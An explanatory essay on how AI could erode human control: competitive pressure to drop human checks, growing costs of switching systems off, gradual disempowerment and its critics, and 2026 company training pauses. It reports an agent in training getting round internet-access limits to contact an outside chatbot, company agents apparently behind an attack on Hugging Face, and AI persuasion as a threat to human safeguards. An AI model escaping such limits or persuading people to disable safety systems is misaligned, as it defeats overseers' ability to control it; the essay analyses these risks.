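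Competition encourages companies to hand over decisions to AI. Suppose companies in an industry spend 3 per cent of their revenue on people who check AI decisions and keep 5 per cent as profit. One company stops checking and cuts its prices by 3 per cent, which leaves its profit margin about the same. A competitor that matches the price but keeps checking makes only about 2 per cent. If the unchecked decisions are usually good, the careful company may not survive long enough to benefit when an unchecked decision goes badly wrong.

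Reliance on a system also makes it harder to stop, even if the off switch still works and the system does nothing to resist. Suppose a board fears its agent may cause a loss of $1 billion. In the first year, switching the agent off would cost $10 million, which would be worthwhile if the chance of the loss was above 1 per cent. Five years later, the employees who could do the agent's work have left, and switching it off would cost $400 million, which would be worthwhile only if the chance was above 40 per cent.

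*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well for two reasons. People influence them deliberately, for example by voting or choosing what to buy. These systems also need people as workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers, so they tend to fail if they treat people too badly. AI that replaced people in most of these roles would weaken both kinds of influence, even if no AI system ever tried to seize power.

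The economic change would begin with wages. Kulveit and colleagues note that labour has received about 60 per cent of American national income for more than a century, while consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent. If AI did most of the work, people would earn a smaller share of national income, and companies would have less reason to make what people wanted. Anticipating this change could speed it up, because students have little reason to spend years learning a skill they expect machines to have soon.

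Kulveit and colleagues distinguish *relative disempowerment*, in which people stay well off but lose their share of influence, from *absolute disempowerment*, in which they struggle to meet basic needs. Suppose people now receive all of an economy's income, and the economy then grows tenfold. If their share falls to 20 per cent, they are twice as rich as before but control only a fifth of the spending. If it falls to 5 per cent, they are half as rich as before. AI companies might also outbid people for land and energy, and the higher prices could make people poorer still.

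A state funded mainly by taxes on AI companies would also need its citizens' work and consent less. Norway is a partial counterexample, since it remains a democracy although oil provides a large share of its public revenue. But it was a democracy before it found the oil, and its government still depends on Norwegians to run the country.

Kulveit and colleagues expect people's loss of influence in one area to cause losses in others. Citizens might vote to protect their jobs, but companies that had grown rich by replacing workers could spend money to change the law and public opinion. In culture, AI systems could produce most of what people read and watch, and become their friends and advisers. Making each AI do what its owner wants would not solve the problem, because an owner under competitive pressure may want it to replace people.

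### Would people let it happen?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, replies that this account leaves out conflict. He says Kulveit and colleagues describe many ways one loss of influence leads to another, but no process that would counteract these losses. People act on what they expect as well as on what has already happened. A rumour that a bank will fail can make its customers withdraw their money and cause the failure. Similarly, workers who expected AI to replace them might strike, or elect a government that banned it, long before it could do their jobs.

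Jedlička borrows a metaphor from the historian Alex Roland, who wrote that a technology opens a door but people decide whether to go through it. Jedlička still isn't optimistic, because he thinks the greatest disruption may come from people's reactions to the approach of advanced AI, which he calls a *social singularity*.

He is right that people can resist, and that forecasts which extend present trends tend to miss this. But Kulveit and colleagues do consider whether people would notice and coordinate, and their reason for doubt still holds despite his criticism. A strike works because the employer needs the strikers' labour. Resistance would therefore be most effective early on, while people still did most of the work, but the harm would be harder to see then. By the time the harm was obvious, people might have much less labour to withhold.

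People also couldn't stop a gradual loss of control by switching off one dangerous system. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classes this loss of control as an unintended result of many AI systems acting together, and concludes that much of the remedy is to manage how society adopts AI and ensure people's economic needs are met. Governments are familiar with such measures, but the measures have to work while companies and countries compete to adopt AI faster.

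### What AI systems could do by autumn 2026

By October 2026 AI systems had passed most experts at some tasks that matter for this argument. The Chinese outlet QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems. In July 2025 the best score on an earlier version of the set was about 5 per cent. The Next Web reported in *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026) that many of the papers came with proofs a computer could check, and that OpenAI warned the others might contain errors.

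Persuasion is more directly connected to power. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026), a study by the UK's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, found that AI persuaded people more effectively than champion debaters did. It was also nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations.

This result counts against Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. It doesn't quite refute the prediction, because people who give to charity may be glad they did. Persuading an engineer to disable a safety system would also be much harder than persuading a stranger to donate. But the study shows that human experts were not close to the limit of persuasion, so safeguards that depend on people saying no are less secure.

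AI was still worse than experts at other work. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) gave agents the research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reported that people had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully. An agent that needs this much help would probably struggle to carry out a long secret plan, though these results describe only a few months of a fast-moving field.

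### Can companies still stop?

AI companies interrupted their own work several times in 2026. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August (*Path to Astra*, 2026). Anthropic halted outside cybersecurity tests and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026).

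OpenAI stopped again in September, after an agent in training got round a restriction on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. According to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), the company paused all other training and testing of its most capable models, and paused their use with tools. It also gave up the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. These decisions are good evidence that people at the leading companies could still stop their systems, and would do so even when it delayed a valuable product.

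The pauses are weaker evidence that people could stop a superhuman system in time. Each pause came after something had gone wrong, and OpenAI didn't discover until a week after the attack on Hugging Face that its own agents were probably responsible. In the published accounts, the models didn't try to prevent the pauses, so these cases don't show how well a pause would work against a capable system that resisted it.

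The companies also decided for themselves when to stop and when to start again, and competition affects both decisions. Anthropic had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It dropped the promise in February 2026, and Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A company without such a lead may reason that pausing would only let a less careful competitor take the lead. If every company reasons this way, they all continue whenever the race is close, which is also when each has the least time for safety work.

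Agreement between companies could change that calculation. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) for the industry to coordinate how fast it moves and for governments to cooperate. OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed that companies needed to pace themselves, and promised to match Anthropic's commitment by letting outside evaluators work inside OpenAI. Meta had delayed one of its models, but Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

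Stopping may also become harder as the companies come to rely on their own systems. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) says Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company added to its software in May. A company can pause training its next model and keep using the present one. But if it also had to stop using the present one, it would need enough engineers who could still do the work themselves.
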